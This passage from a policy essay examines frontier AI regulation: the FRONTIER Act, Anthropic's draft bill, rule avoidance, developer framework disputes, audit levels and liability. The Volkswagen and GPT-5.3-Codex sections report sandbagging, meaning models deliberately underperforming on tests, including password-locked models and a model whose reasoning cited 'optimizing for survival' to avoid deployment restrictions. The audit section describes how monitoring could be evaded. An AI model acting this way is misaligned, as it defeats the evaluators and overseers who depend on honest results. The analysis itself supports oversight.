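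Each large developer would hire an auditor every year to report whether it had "substantially complied" with its framework. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The largest developers would also need a verification organisation licensed by the Under Secretary, which would report at least every six months on whether their precautions were good enough. The test would be whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree about that.

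The bill thus leaves the hardest judgement about a developer to a private verifier, which officials would judge in turn. The Under Secretary would have to find that the verifier was independent of the AI industry and that its methods were adequate. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem, recommended an adequate remedy and been ignored. Verifiers therefore have a reason to report problems early. They have less reason to fear lawsuits from victims of a catastrophe, who could sue only over death or serious injury and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

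The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment of a very large developer at any time, for example to reproduce earlier findings or check that the company had corrected a fault. The bill comes closest here to letting officials treat A and B differently. They could have A's results reproduced but not B's, without making any finding about A's honesty.

The bill's ban on false statements resembles California's and has the same good-faith exception. But it covers only the reports that accompany new models, and only inaccuracies or false impressions that the developer creates "knowingly". If B sincerely makes a careless and false claim in such a report, it may be liable in California but not under this provision. The exception will rarely apply, because a company that knows it is misleading people will seldom be acting in good faith, though it might protect one that deliberately left out details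 to avoid helping hackers. A separate provision, which has no good-faith exception, penalises material misrepresentations or omissions in the reports that the largest developers must send the Under Secretary after each assessment.

The rule on incident reports is stricter. The 72 hours would start when a developer learned facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident had occurred. Under California's wording, OpenAI could argue that it discovered its 2026 incident only in July, when it understood what the unauthorised traffic meant. Under the federal wording, someone would have to decide whether the facts its engineers had in May were already enough to support that belief. They could do this without judging whether anyone had lied.

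Fathom, which promotes independent verification, calls the bill the most complete federal framework of its kind. In a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office, Democratic co-sponsor Scott Peters welcomes uniform standards in place of differing state laws. However, DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the June discussion draft within hours of its release. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records the bill's introduction and referral to two committees on 23 July.

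### Who could stop a model

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce use emergency power only where there is an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A 45-day provisional order would need only a preliminary determination. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would have to decide within another 30. The government would have to show "adequate evidence" for the order to a hearing officer, whom the Secretary could appoint.

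After a hearing, or if the developer did not ask for one, the Secretary could issue a final order for 90 days and renew it on new findings. The developer could then challenge the order in the federal district court in Washington, which could set it aside if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Before a final order, a court could review the provisional one only on a claim that the emergency power itself, or the Secretary's authority under the act, was unconstitutional. If the provisional order lapsed and no final order followed, the developer could never bring the ordinary challenge. A company that thought the Secretary had suspended its model to punish its political speech might be unable to take that complaint to court for 45 days, and perhaps not afterwards either.

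The bill does limit officials in other ways. The Secretary could not repeat a provisional order unless the facts were materially different, and would have to notify Congress within three days of issuing one. The section would also be the only lawful way for anyone in the executive branch, including the President, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But an official could try to avoid this limit by giving a different reason for the restriction. A court would then have to decide whether that reason was genuine, which means judging the government's good faith.

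Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, would require the Commerce Department to petition a federal court before blocking a model. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes similar thresholds for harm, but the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. According to Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. It would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

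The draft takes more on trust with evaluators. They would register with the Commerce Department but certify their own fitness, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, whom Hashim quotes, expects such evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem only for the largest developers, because other large developers' annual audits would not require a licensed auditor either. Under that act, the Under Secretary could at least set tougher rules for verifiers later, whereas Anthropic's draft would never let the department set standards for evaluators. However, Hashim thinks the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in its provisions on security, containment failures and automated AI research.

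Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the role of the courts in a reply quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He wrote that the power to halt a model was substantial and needed protection against abuse, but that the bar should not be so high that nobody could use the power in an emergency. Anthropic had reason to worry about such abuse, having been the subject of a government export-control letter in June 2026. But Cimino also wrote that the bill would leave export controls and other national security powers in place, so it would not have stopped the government from sending such a letter.

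Mowshowitz replies that some AI disasters would be irreversible, so the government should be able to halt a model first and argue about it afterwards. The evaluator chosen by the developer may also be the government's only source of information from inside the company. This second point seems stronger to me, because a court needs evidence even if it defers to no one.

Mowshowitz would prefer a formal power to halt a model, with a quick way to challenge the order in court afterward. That would address much of Anthropic's worry about abuse without leaving a dangerous model running while lawyers prepare a case. The FRONTIER Act provides the power but delays the challenge. The Act would be better if it allowed a judge to review a provisional order within days.

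### Whether federal law should override the states

Both proposals would override much of state frontier AI law, including SB 53. Hashim reports that Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Cimino has since promised to revise the language on state law and to make clear that states can still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model.

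Senator Maria Cantwell's framework for frontier AI has raised the same dispute. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a review for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that a federal framework could help consumers and industry only if it overrides state laws, because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing. A single law would spare companies from several attorneys general interpreting the same duty differently. But it would also concentrate judgement in one federal department. If officials there favoured a company or held a grudge against it, state officials would have fewer powers to correct the mistake.

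### Where judgement enters each system

The table compares the two systems in force with the two federal proposals with the most specific terms. The penalties entry for Anthropic's draft comes from the policy framework behind it, which Quartz (2026) described in June.

| Point of entry | SB 53 | EU AI Act and code | FRONTIER Act (July text) | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to operate | No approval needed | No approval needed | Annual filing and fee; no judgement of character | No approval needed |
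| Depth of inspection | No inspection power | AI Office can seek information and evaluate models; signatories can expect fewer requests | Under Secretary can order extra assessments of the largest developers | Evaluators certify themselves; developers may pay them |
| Reading an ambiguous duty | Developer first, then a court | Developer first, then the AI Office | Licensed verifiers judge the largest developers' precautions | Commerce cannot define what counts as a safe model |
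| Penalty | Up to $1 million, by severity; honest and reasonable statements exempt | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; code commitments count | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Tied to global revenue; rises with repeated violations |
| Emergency order | None | Commission can request restriction or recall | Secretary acts first; court review comes later | Court decides first, without deference |

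## How a company can keep to the wording of a rule and defeat its purpose

Nobody can directly measure how likely an AI model is to help cause a catastrophe. Lawmakers therefore base duties on something measurable that usually accompanies the danger, such as the amount of computation used to train a model or its score on a test. A company can comply by making its model safer, but it is often cheaper to change the measured value without reducing the danger.

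Suppose a rule requires extra safeguards for any model that correctly answers more than half of 200 questions about dangerous viruses. If nothing depended on the score, it would be a fair guide to what the model could teach a terrorist. But the rule gives a developer whose model scores 52% a reason to train it to do badly on questions in that format. The score might drop to 48%, but the model would still give the same help to anyone who phrased the questions differently. Honest developers would be worse off too, because officials could no longer trust a score of 48% from anyone. Economists call this Goodhart's law: a measure becomes less reliable once people can gain from changing it.

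### Avoidance, evasion and the ground between them

A developer can lawfully avoid the rule by training a smaller, less capable model that stays under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The public also faces less risk, so the rule has arguably worked. A developer that trains above the threshold and reports a false figure is evading the rule illegally.

In a harder case, a developer might train a very large model, keep it for its own use, and train a small model on its answers until the small one performs almost as well. The developer could then argue that the small model falls below the threshold. This would be rules-lawyering, the use of a rule's literal wording to defeat its purpose. The argument might fail, because a recital to the AI Act counts the computation used to generate synthetic training data, but a company could make it sincerely.

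*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) calls this middle ground "avoision", meaning conduct that complies with the letter of the law, runs against its intent and benefits the company. None of these conditions concerns the company's motives. A developer may prefer small models because they cost less to run, and an official who sees only the small model can't tell whether the threshold influenced the choice. Applying the term also requires agreement on the law's intent. The drafters of the AI Act wanted to promote innovation as well as protect safety and fundamental rights, and a company can usually claim to be serving one of these aims.

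### Three ways around the EU AI Act

Yew and colleagues sort the possible strategies by how much of the Act the company must still obey afterwards.

A company can avoid the obligations in the EU's AI Act by staying outside its scope. The Act covers companies outside the EU if the output of their AI systems is used inside it. A foreign firm might run a model that scores European job applicants, then send the scores to staff abroad who decide whom to reject. The firm could argue that the applicants receive a human decision, not the output of an AI system. But people tend to rely too much on advice from AI, and if the staff nearly always follow the scores, the model's errors still harm the applicants. The drafters partly foresaw this, and a recital extends the Act to output that a foreign company intends for use in the EU. The firm could still argue that the output used there came from its staff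 and not from the model.

A company can also claim an exemption. The Act exempts models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development, and it does not clearly exclude commercial research. A developer could label a project as research, avoid the Act's duties, and ignore it when the project's data or methods are used in a product. The same team often does both research and product work, so its members may not know when their project stopped being only research. The exemption for open-source models is less useful to frontier developers, because it does not cover general-purpose models that pose systemic risk.

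The remaining strategies leave the company under the Act but in a less demanding category. A model's performance on benchmarks, or standard tests, can place it in the systemic-risk category. To avoid this, a developer could publish only the benchmarks on which its model looks ordinary, or train the model to underperform. Yew and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained versions of GPT-4 and Claude to score differently depending on whether the prompt contained a password. An inspector who didn't know the password could see only the weaker performance.

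Yew and colleagues were listing possibilities. The Act was new, they had little evidence of companies doing any of this, and they drew largely on examples from other industries. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, for instance, seed producers altered plants with radiation and chemicals, which the rules did not cover. The financial motive they describe also fits small firms better than frontier developers. They cite an estimate that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some systems. A company that spends billions on its models is unlikely to take a legal risk to save that much, though it might take one to avoid a delayed release or an embarrassing disclosure.

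### German banks that estimated their own risks

The evidence from German banks is much better, because researchers could compare what the banks predicted with what happened. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) studied a 2007 reform that let banks use their own statistical models to calculate their required capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. For each borrower, a bank estimated the probability of default within a year. A higher estimate meant it needed more capital for the loan, so every bank had a reason to estimate low.

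Of the 1,603 banks in the sample, the 45 largest chose the new system. They made about half of the loans. They moved their loans to the new system one group at a time, because supervisors had to approve the statistical models for each group. So for several years, the same bank estimated default probabilities both for loans where the estimate affected its capital and for loans where it did not yet.

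Between 2008 and 2012, the banks' estimated default rates averaged 1.8% for loans where the estimate affected capital and 2.6% for the other loans. But the loans with the lower estimates defaulted more often, at 2.1% to 3.0% a year, compared with 1.9% to 2.6% for the others. Behn and colleagues also looked at firms that borrowed from two of these banks at once, where only one bank's estimate affected its capital. Those estimates were 22% to 29% lower than the other bank's estimates for the same firms. By a rough calculation, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76%, if the formula had used actual default rates.

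The gap appeared every year and only in the loans under the new system, so the financial crisis does not explain it. The banks seem to have known about the risk, because they charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, 8.8% on average against 7.9%. The underestimates were worst where a low estimate saved the most capital, and among banks that were short of capital.

Even so, the study does not show that anyone at these banks lied. Behn and colleagues found no sign that banks cut their existing estimates when a group of loans moved to the new system. The underestimates were larger for loans issued after the reform, and the researchers think the banks' models became less accurate as the banks' incentives changed. They write that their paper is not about outright fraud. A bank's staff could have chosen, from several defensible statistical methods, those that gave lower numbers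 without deciding to mislead a supervisor.

Supervisors had approved all of these models. The pattern became clear only when researchers compared many banks' predictions with several years of defaults. They did not need to know anyone's motives to find it. AI regulators can't do the same for catastrophic risk, because they have no series of past catastrophes to compare with developers' predictions.

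### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen's motive is not in doubt. The company fitted diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. American law expressly banned such "defeat devices", so this was evasion. After researchers measured the cars' emissions on the road in 2014, Volkswagen gave regulators false explanations for more than a year. It admitted the truth in September 2015 and pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017.

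Yew and colleagues compare these devices with AI models that a developer has trained to underperform in tests. But a gap between tests and ordinary use is weaker evidence of bad faith by an AI developer than by a carmaker. Somebody at Volkswagen had to write the software, whereas an AI model can underperform in tests without anyone at the company intending it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found a near-final version of the coding model sometimes underperforming on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases the model's written reasoning referred to "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. A regulator who discovered such a gap would have to find out whether the developer had caused it, known about it and kept quiet, or missed it.

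### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and treated it as its first model with "High" capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) when the company used a model at that level internally on a large scale. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had deployed the model without these safeguards and had therefore violated its framework and, as a result, SB 53.

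OpenAI had anticipated the complaint in the system card, the safety document that accompanied the model. It wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when high hacking ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability.

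The framework's text partly supports each side. In OpenAI's table, the words "in conjunction with" appear in the column that describes the risk, but the column that lists the safeguards contains no such condition, which favours the Midas Project. However, a separate entry on long-range autonomy requires a report on misalignment safeguards for any autonomous model that also reaches the High level in some category. That entry would add little for cybersecurity if high hacking ability alone triggered the safeguards.

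Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). However, an outside reader was unsure about the same duty ten months earlier, before anyone had a stake in the answer. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, listed the misalignment safeguards among the consequences of high hacking ability but qualified this with "probably".

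OpenAI's claim about the model is weaker than its reading of the text. The company admitted that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. Its system card reports that US government testers saw the model make progress on difficult hacking tasks over tens of hours. However, the model solved none of the challenges in an outside test of multi-stage attacks.

OpenAI also handled uncertainty inconsistently. It classed the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but it treated long-range autonomy as absent although it could not measure that well either. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, it would have had to provide the safeguards even under its own reading of the rule. If they were required, it seems not to have provided them. It monitored the model's internal use only after the fact, and acknowledged that this would not be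 adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal deployment.

Poor drafting explains much of this dispute, but not why OpenAI waited until the release to clarify the wording. An earlier clarification would have shown that the company was not fitting the rule to the model. Yet a company that wanted to hide a breach would probably not have published the ambiguity, its interpretation and the weakness of its monitoring in one document. The best evidence of its intent would be OpenAI's internal messages from early 2025, when it was writing the framework, and from the weeks before the release. This was an honest disagreement about a badly written text if the drafters had always meant to include the condition, but much closer to bad faith if the condition first came up when the safeguards threatened to delay the launch.

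### What has happened since

No authority has publicly decided which reading was right. In February the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. In late September it subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation that included the Hugging Face incident, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

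California sued OpenAI in mid-November. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) describes accusations of deceptive safety claims and of endangering the public. The state alleges that OpenAI "knowingly" developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The suit therefore raises the question of what people at the company knew, which an ordinary claim that a developer departed from its framework need not raise. But the state presents the suit as a response to cybersecurity incidents, so the court may never have to decide what the framework required in February.

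The Hugging Face incident also undermined OpenAI's earlier defence. Nolan (2026) notes in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that the models involved reportedly operated on their own for days, so they seem to have had the autonomy that OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now.

The Midas Project made further allegations in September, concerning OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI had published the framework in May to explain how its practices meet legal requirements, and committed in it to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), none of the system cards for OpenAI's three major releases since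 then contained these tiers. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, and pointed to its evaluations under the Preparedness Framework. But the Midas Project says those evaluations do not assess loss of control.

Ambiguity would be a poor defence here, because a company has either assigned a tier or it hasn't. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers without publishing them. An official could ask to see them and check when OpenAI wrote them, without judging its motives.

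### Similar disputes at xAI, Google and Anthropic

The Midas Project has made similar complaints about other developers. Gallagher describes several of them on the group's behalf in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, so the account comes from the accuser.

xAI's August 2025 framework barred the deployment of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and explained that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Poor drafting is a weak excuse when the limit is a plain number, unless the framework made an exception for such models. xAI later released another model that scored 49%. It may really have become more honest, or xAI may have trained it with the test in mind, and the score cannot show which.

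Google's framework requires new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had also carried out new ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on a new model. If so, the spokesperson's answer was false, though perhaps unknowingly. A false answer would matter more in judging Google's good faith than any argument about the word "material", and the company's records would settle whether the answer was false.

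The April 2026 claim against Anthropic depends on the definition of "publicly". Under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company must publish a discussion of the risks when it "publicly" deploys a model significantly more capable than those in its latest risk report. It published one for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, when it announced the model and extended access to 40 more organisations. But partners including Apple and JPMorganChase had already been using the model for several weeks.

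Smith's *Anthropic May Have Violated Its Own RSP*, an AI-generated summary of a LessWrong post, reports the critic's argument that if access for 40 organisations made the deployment public, so did access for the earlier partners. Anthropic had described the earlier release as limited research access for a small set of customers, a reasonable but not obvious distinction. The critic thought the delay made little difference to catastrophic risk and mainly doubted Anthropic's ability to follow a checklist. Unclear drafting or carelessness seems more likely than bad faith, since Anthropic published a detailed analysis when it announced the model.

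Even if Anthropic broke its policy, it may not have broken SB 53. Shortly before the law took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. OpenAI now has two documents as well, which is confusing. Nolan treated the company's Preparedness Framework as legally binding in February and as voluntary in July.

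Keeping two documents is perhaps the closest that frontier developers have come to avoision. The companies do what SB 53 requires, but they may put their most demanding promises in the document that the law does not cover. This need not be cynical, since a company may intend to keep those promises but not want to be fined if it fails. The Midas Project suspects that Anthropic was minimising its commitments, but Anthropic's duties under SB 53 are the same whether or not that is true.

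## How strict rules must be when no developer is trusted

If regulators cannot tell which developers will follow a rule's wording while defeating its purpose, they have to write the rule as though every developer would. The rule then has to be stricter than the danger alone would justify, and it restricts honest companies just as much as the others.

### A limit that holds against every company

This example uses invented numbers because nobody can yet reliably measure the risk from an AI model. Let R be the highest risk that the public should accept from a model, and let g be the amount by which a company can lower its measured risk without lowering the real risk. To keep the real risk of every company's model at or below R, the limit on measured risk must be R minus g.

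Suppose the highest acceptable risk, R, is 10, and a developer can lower its model's measured risk by up to g, which is 4. If the regulator set the limit at 10, a model with a real risk of 14 could pass, so the limit has to be 6. Developer B has a model with a real risk of 8 and honestly reports 8, so the limit blocks it. Developer A has a model with a real risk of 10 but makes it look like 6 and passes. Both models are acceptable, but the rule blocks the safer one because its developer was honest.

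B could make its model safer until the real risk fell to 6. The public would gain a little, but B would have paid for more safety than the regulator wanted. B could also copy A's methods, which would probably cost less, so a strict limit can push honest companies into manipulating their measurements. If g reached 10, the limit would fall to zero and the regulator would have to ban such models.

The regulator could relax the limit for B alone if it knew that B would report honestly, which is the main reason to judge good faith. If it applies the same limit to everyone, it has to keep the limit at 6 as long as even one company is able and willing to lower its reported results by 4 points.

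Better verification would also help B. Suppose inspectors test each model with questions that its developer has never seen, and g falls from 4 to 1. The limit can then rise to 9, and B's model passes without anyone judging B's character. But the regulator still has to guess g, because it has no equivalent of the German banks' default records. It will let dangerous models through if its guess is too low and block safe ones if its guess is too high. It may not find out which mistake it has made until something goes badly wrong.

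### What auditors would have to see

How much verification can reduce g depends on what auditors are allowed to see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four "AI Assurance Levels", from a short check of one system to continuous verification of a whole company. The last column of the table gives its January 2026 estimates of when each level would be feasible.

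| Level | Access | What it could detect | What it would miss | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks or months of sending prompts to several versions of one system; some internal documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documents | Any intentional concealment | Already |
| 2, moderate | Months with safety documents, incident records, samples of logs and partial access to models' internals | Sloppy practice; favourable test results picked from many | Long-running concealment; undisclosed training runs | Early to mid-2026 |
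| 3, high | Years with full access to every model, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous access, tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

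At level 1, auditors take most of what the company tells them at face value. At level 2, they rely mainly on evidence they have gathered themselves, for example by rerunning some of the company's tests and checking that the model they are examining is the one customers use. But they still assume that the parts they sample are typical and that the company isn't actively deceiving them, so they could miss Developer A's old incident. They would ask for records of past incidents, but managers who had hidden one from the regulator would presumably leave it out.

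Auditors at level 3 would catch most concealment, because they could read internal messages about safety and follow major decisions as the company made them. But they would still assume that the monitoring equipment worked and that at least one auditor was honest and competent. A company determined to cheat might tamper with the software that reports how its chips are being used, then train a model that the auditors never hear about. Brundage and colleagues accept that a very sceptical outsider would not rely on level 3 when the stakes were very high.

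Level 4 is the only level at which auditors allow for the possibility that the company has corrupted the monitoring, so it is the only one meant to withstand deliberate deception. The chips would have to supply cryptographic evidence of what they were running, and inspectors would take some apart to look for tampering. Several audit teams would work separately, and employees could earn bounties for reporting hidden computation. Brundage and colleagues borrowed this level of confidence from arms control, where each side must allow for the other cheating, and they think it might one day be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

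This makes audits less useful for relaxing a limit than they first appear. A level 2 audit might reduce g almost to zero for a company that is merely careless, but leave it close to 4 for a determined deceiver. A limit that holds against both must stay near 6. The regulator can raise it only by assuming that no developer is a determined deceiver, which is a judgement about the good faith of the whole industry instead of one company. A level 2 audit would still be worth having, since carelessness can also cause a catastrophe.

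On the January estimates, level 2 is the most a regulator could realistically demand at the end of 2026, and only with investment in protecting companies' secrets and agreeing on methods. The dates for levels 3 and 4 assumed that significant investment would begin soon. Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

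Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. A level 1 audit would cost an estimated $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the highest levels several million dollars a year. These estimates are very uncertain, but any frontier developer could afford such amounts. Developers may worry more about giving outsiders access to their model weights, since each additional person with access increases the risk of theft. Secure rooms and monitored computers reduce this risk, but the tools for testing large models under these conditions are immature.

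Auditor independence is also hard to achieve. Many of the people qualified to audit a frontier developer own shares in one. Level 3 would require someone other than the audited company to pay, which would rule out the annual audits in the FRONTIER Act's July text, because the developer would hire the auditor. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification. Someone must judge whether the justification was adequate, but that judgement is about a particular refusal, which the company can explain and an arbitrator can review.

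### Anti-avoidance standards from tax law

Tax authorities have had the same problem for much longer. A legislature that closes each loophole after someone finds it will always be late. Many countries have therefore added a general standard that denies tax benefits to schemes that obey the letter of tax law but defeat its purpose.

The United Kingdom's version, in the *Finance Act 2013*, covers arrangements where it would be reasonable to conclude that getting a tax advantage was one of the main purposes. Such an arrangement is abusive if entering into it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". This double use of "reasonable" protects taxpayers, because a scheme is not abusive if sensible people could disagree about whether it was reasonable. Relevant factors include whether the results fit the policy behind the tax provisions, whether the scheme involved contrived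 or abnormal steps, and whether it was intended to exploit a shortcoming in the law. Having followed established practice that the tax authority, HMRC, accepted at the time counts in the taxpayer's favour.

A similar standard for AI would work well against some of the tricks described earlier. Training a model to score 48% instead of 52% on the virus test has no obvious use except to avoid the extra safeguards, and the danger remains. An official could infer the purpose from the circumstances and call this abusive without reading anyone's emails. The standard would be harder to apply to a developer that trains a small model on a large one's answers, because doing so also makes ordinary commercial sense.

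American tax law has a related test, which Congress wrote into statute in 2010. A transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from tax, and it must have a substantial purpose other than tax. The first half could be adapted for AI without judging purpose, by checking whether retraining reduced how much a terrorist could learn from the model or only lowered its score. But somebody has to be able to measure how much a terrorist could learn. If officials could do that reliably, g would already be small and they would have less need of the standard.

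Officials would still have to decide what the law's policy was and what a reasonable developer would do. British law does not let the official who suspects abuse make that decision alone. Under Section 211 of the Act, HMRC must show in court both that the arrangements are abusive and that its adjustments are just and reasonable. It must also complete set procedures before its adjustments take effect, which can include asking an outside advisory panel for an opinion. An AI regulator could adopt the same safeguards, but they take time. Delay is a bigger problem for an AI regulator because it cannot recall model weights that a developer has published, while HMRC can still collect unpaid tax years later.

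The standard would therefore help mainly by deterring developers from trying tricks. A company that expects to lose whatever it gains from a trick has less reason to invest in one. It might also ask the regulator beforehand whether a testing method is acceptable, since an accepted method would be easier to defend.

### Making the developer prove that a model is safe

HMRC has to prove abuse, but an AI law could put the burden of proof on the developer by forbidding a release until the company has shown that its model is safe enough. The developer would usually do this with a safety case, which Brundage and colleagues define as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that justifies the safety of a system. Developer B might argue that its model lacks the knowledge to help a novice make a biological weapon, and that the company's filters would block the answer even if someone drew such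 knowledge out of the model. It would support each claim with test results, and a reviewer could challenge either one.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is poor. Suppose the highest acceptable risk is 10 and, after all the tests, a model's real risk could be anywhere from 7 to 12. The developer can release the model if the government must prove danger, but not if the developer must prove safety. Anthropic's draft bill would put the burden on the Commerce Department. There is a good argument for placing it instead on whoever can most easily produce the evidence, which is nearly always the developer.

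Placing the burden of proof on developers also helps an honest company escape a limit meant for dishonest ones. If B's model has a real risk of 8, B has a strong reason to open its logs and let outsiders run their own tests. A company that had disguised its risk would find that harder, because its logs, the test results and its employees' accounts would all have to agree. The regulator could tell the two companies apart by the evidence they produce, without judging their character.

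However, a developer can also write a persuasive safety case for a dangerous model. It chooses which dangers to discuss and which tests to report, so there is again a gap g, this time between how safe the argument makes the model look and how safe it is. Level 2 auditors would verify most or all of a safety case, but they would assume that the company wasn't actively deceiving them. Auditors would directly verify every important part only at level 3 and above.

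Officials also have to decide when they have seen enough evidence. No amount of testing proves that a model will never do something terrible, so officials can always ask for another experiment. They can keep asking a developer they distrust for more and stop early with one they like, and in both cases truthfully say that they were judging only the safety case. A rule that fixed the required experiments in advance would prevent this, but developers would then know exactly which experiments to prepare for.

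### Making developers pay for harm regardless of fault

Strict liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful and honest. A victim wouldn't need to show that B's tests were inadequate or that anybody at B knew it. It also avoids the problem of measured risk, because the company pays for actual harm. A developer that trained its model to score 48% on a test would still be liable if the model then helped someone spread a virus.

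In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (Institute for Law and AI working paper, 2026), O'Keefe and Frazier note that liability of this general kind encourages companies to find the most effective precautions themselves. The regulator doesn't have to know what those are. For harms a company can afford to pay for, this is an attractive alternative to judging its motives.

Liability works much less well for catastrophes, because a company cannot lose more than it has. Imagine a developer worth $100 billion that is considering a release with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is only $1 billion, since bankruptcy would wipe out the rest of its debt, so it might rationally go ahead for a profit of $2 billion. O'Keefe and Frazier also cite Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who argue from experience in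 cybersecurity that liability and insurance will not be enough.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that might easily have been catastrophes, so that companies would pay for the largest risks while they still could. This would improve their incentives, but it would bring back much of the judgement that strict liability was supposed to avoid, because a court would have to estimate how close an accident had come to being a catastrophe, perhaps of a kind that has never happened.

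Even ordinary strict liability leaves questions about causation. If a terrorist used B's model, a rival's model and two textbooks, a court must decide how much B's model contributed. Courts regularly decide similar questions about events, and they can do so without finding that B is trustworthy. But if B has deleted its logs, the question can be very hard to answer, and the court would then have to decide whether B deleted them innocently.

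### When a rule costs less than a standard

A general anti-avoidance clause, a safety case and a duty of reasonable care all leave somebody to decide later what the law requires. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared the costs of rules, which settle this in advance, with those of standards, which leave it until afterwards. A rule usually costs more to create, because lawmakers have to investigate the problem before they write it. A standard costs more to use, because people must work out what it will require and a court or official must investigate each case. A rule is therefore more likely to be worth its extra cost when the law will apply to many similar decisions.

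Speed limits are an easy case for rules because one investigation of a road can guide millions of drivers, whereas frontier AI has few companies. Suppose a good rule about model testing cost $30 million more to write than a standard, but saved $1 million in legal and expert fees on each decision. With eight developers each making four major releases a year, the rule would apply 32 times annually. If it stayed useful for a year, it would save $32 million, slightly more than its extra cost. If new methods made it obsolete after six months, it would save only $16 million. These figures are invented too, but they suggest why a field with few companies and fast change should lean towards standards, much as Schuett and colleagues recommend.

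The conclusion depends heavily on how much a rule saves per decision. If uncertainty about a standard delays a release for a month, the developer could lose far more than $1 million. If a rule saved $10 million per decision, it would pay for itself after three decisions. The pace of change is therefore a stronger argument for standards than the small number of companies. An obsolete rule wastes the money spent on it and can also direct officials towards the wrong models, as a training threshold that missed o1-mini would have done.

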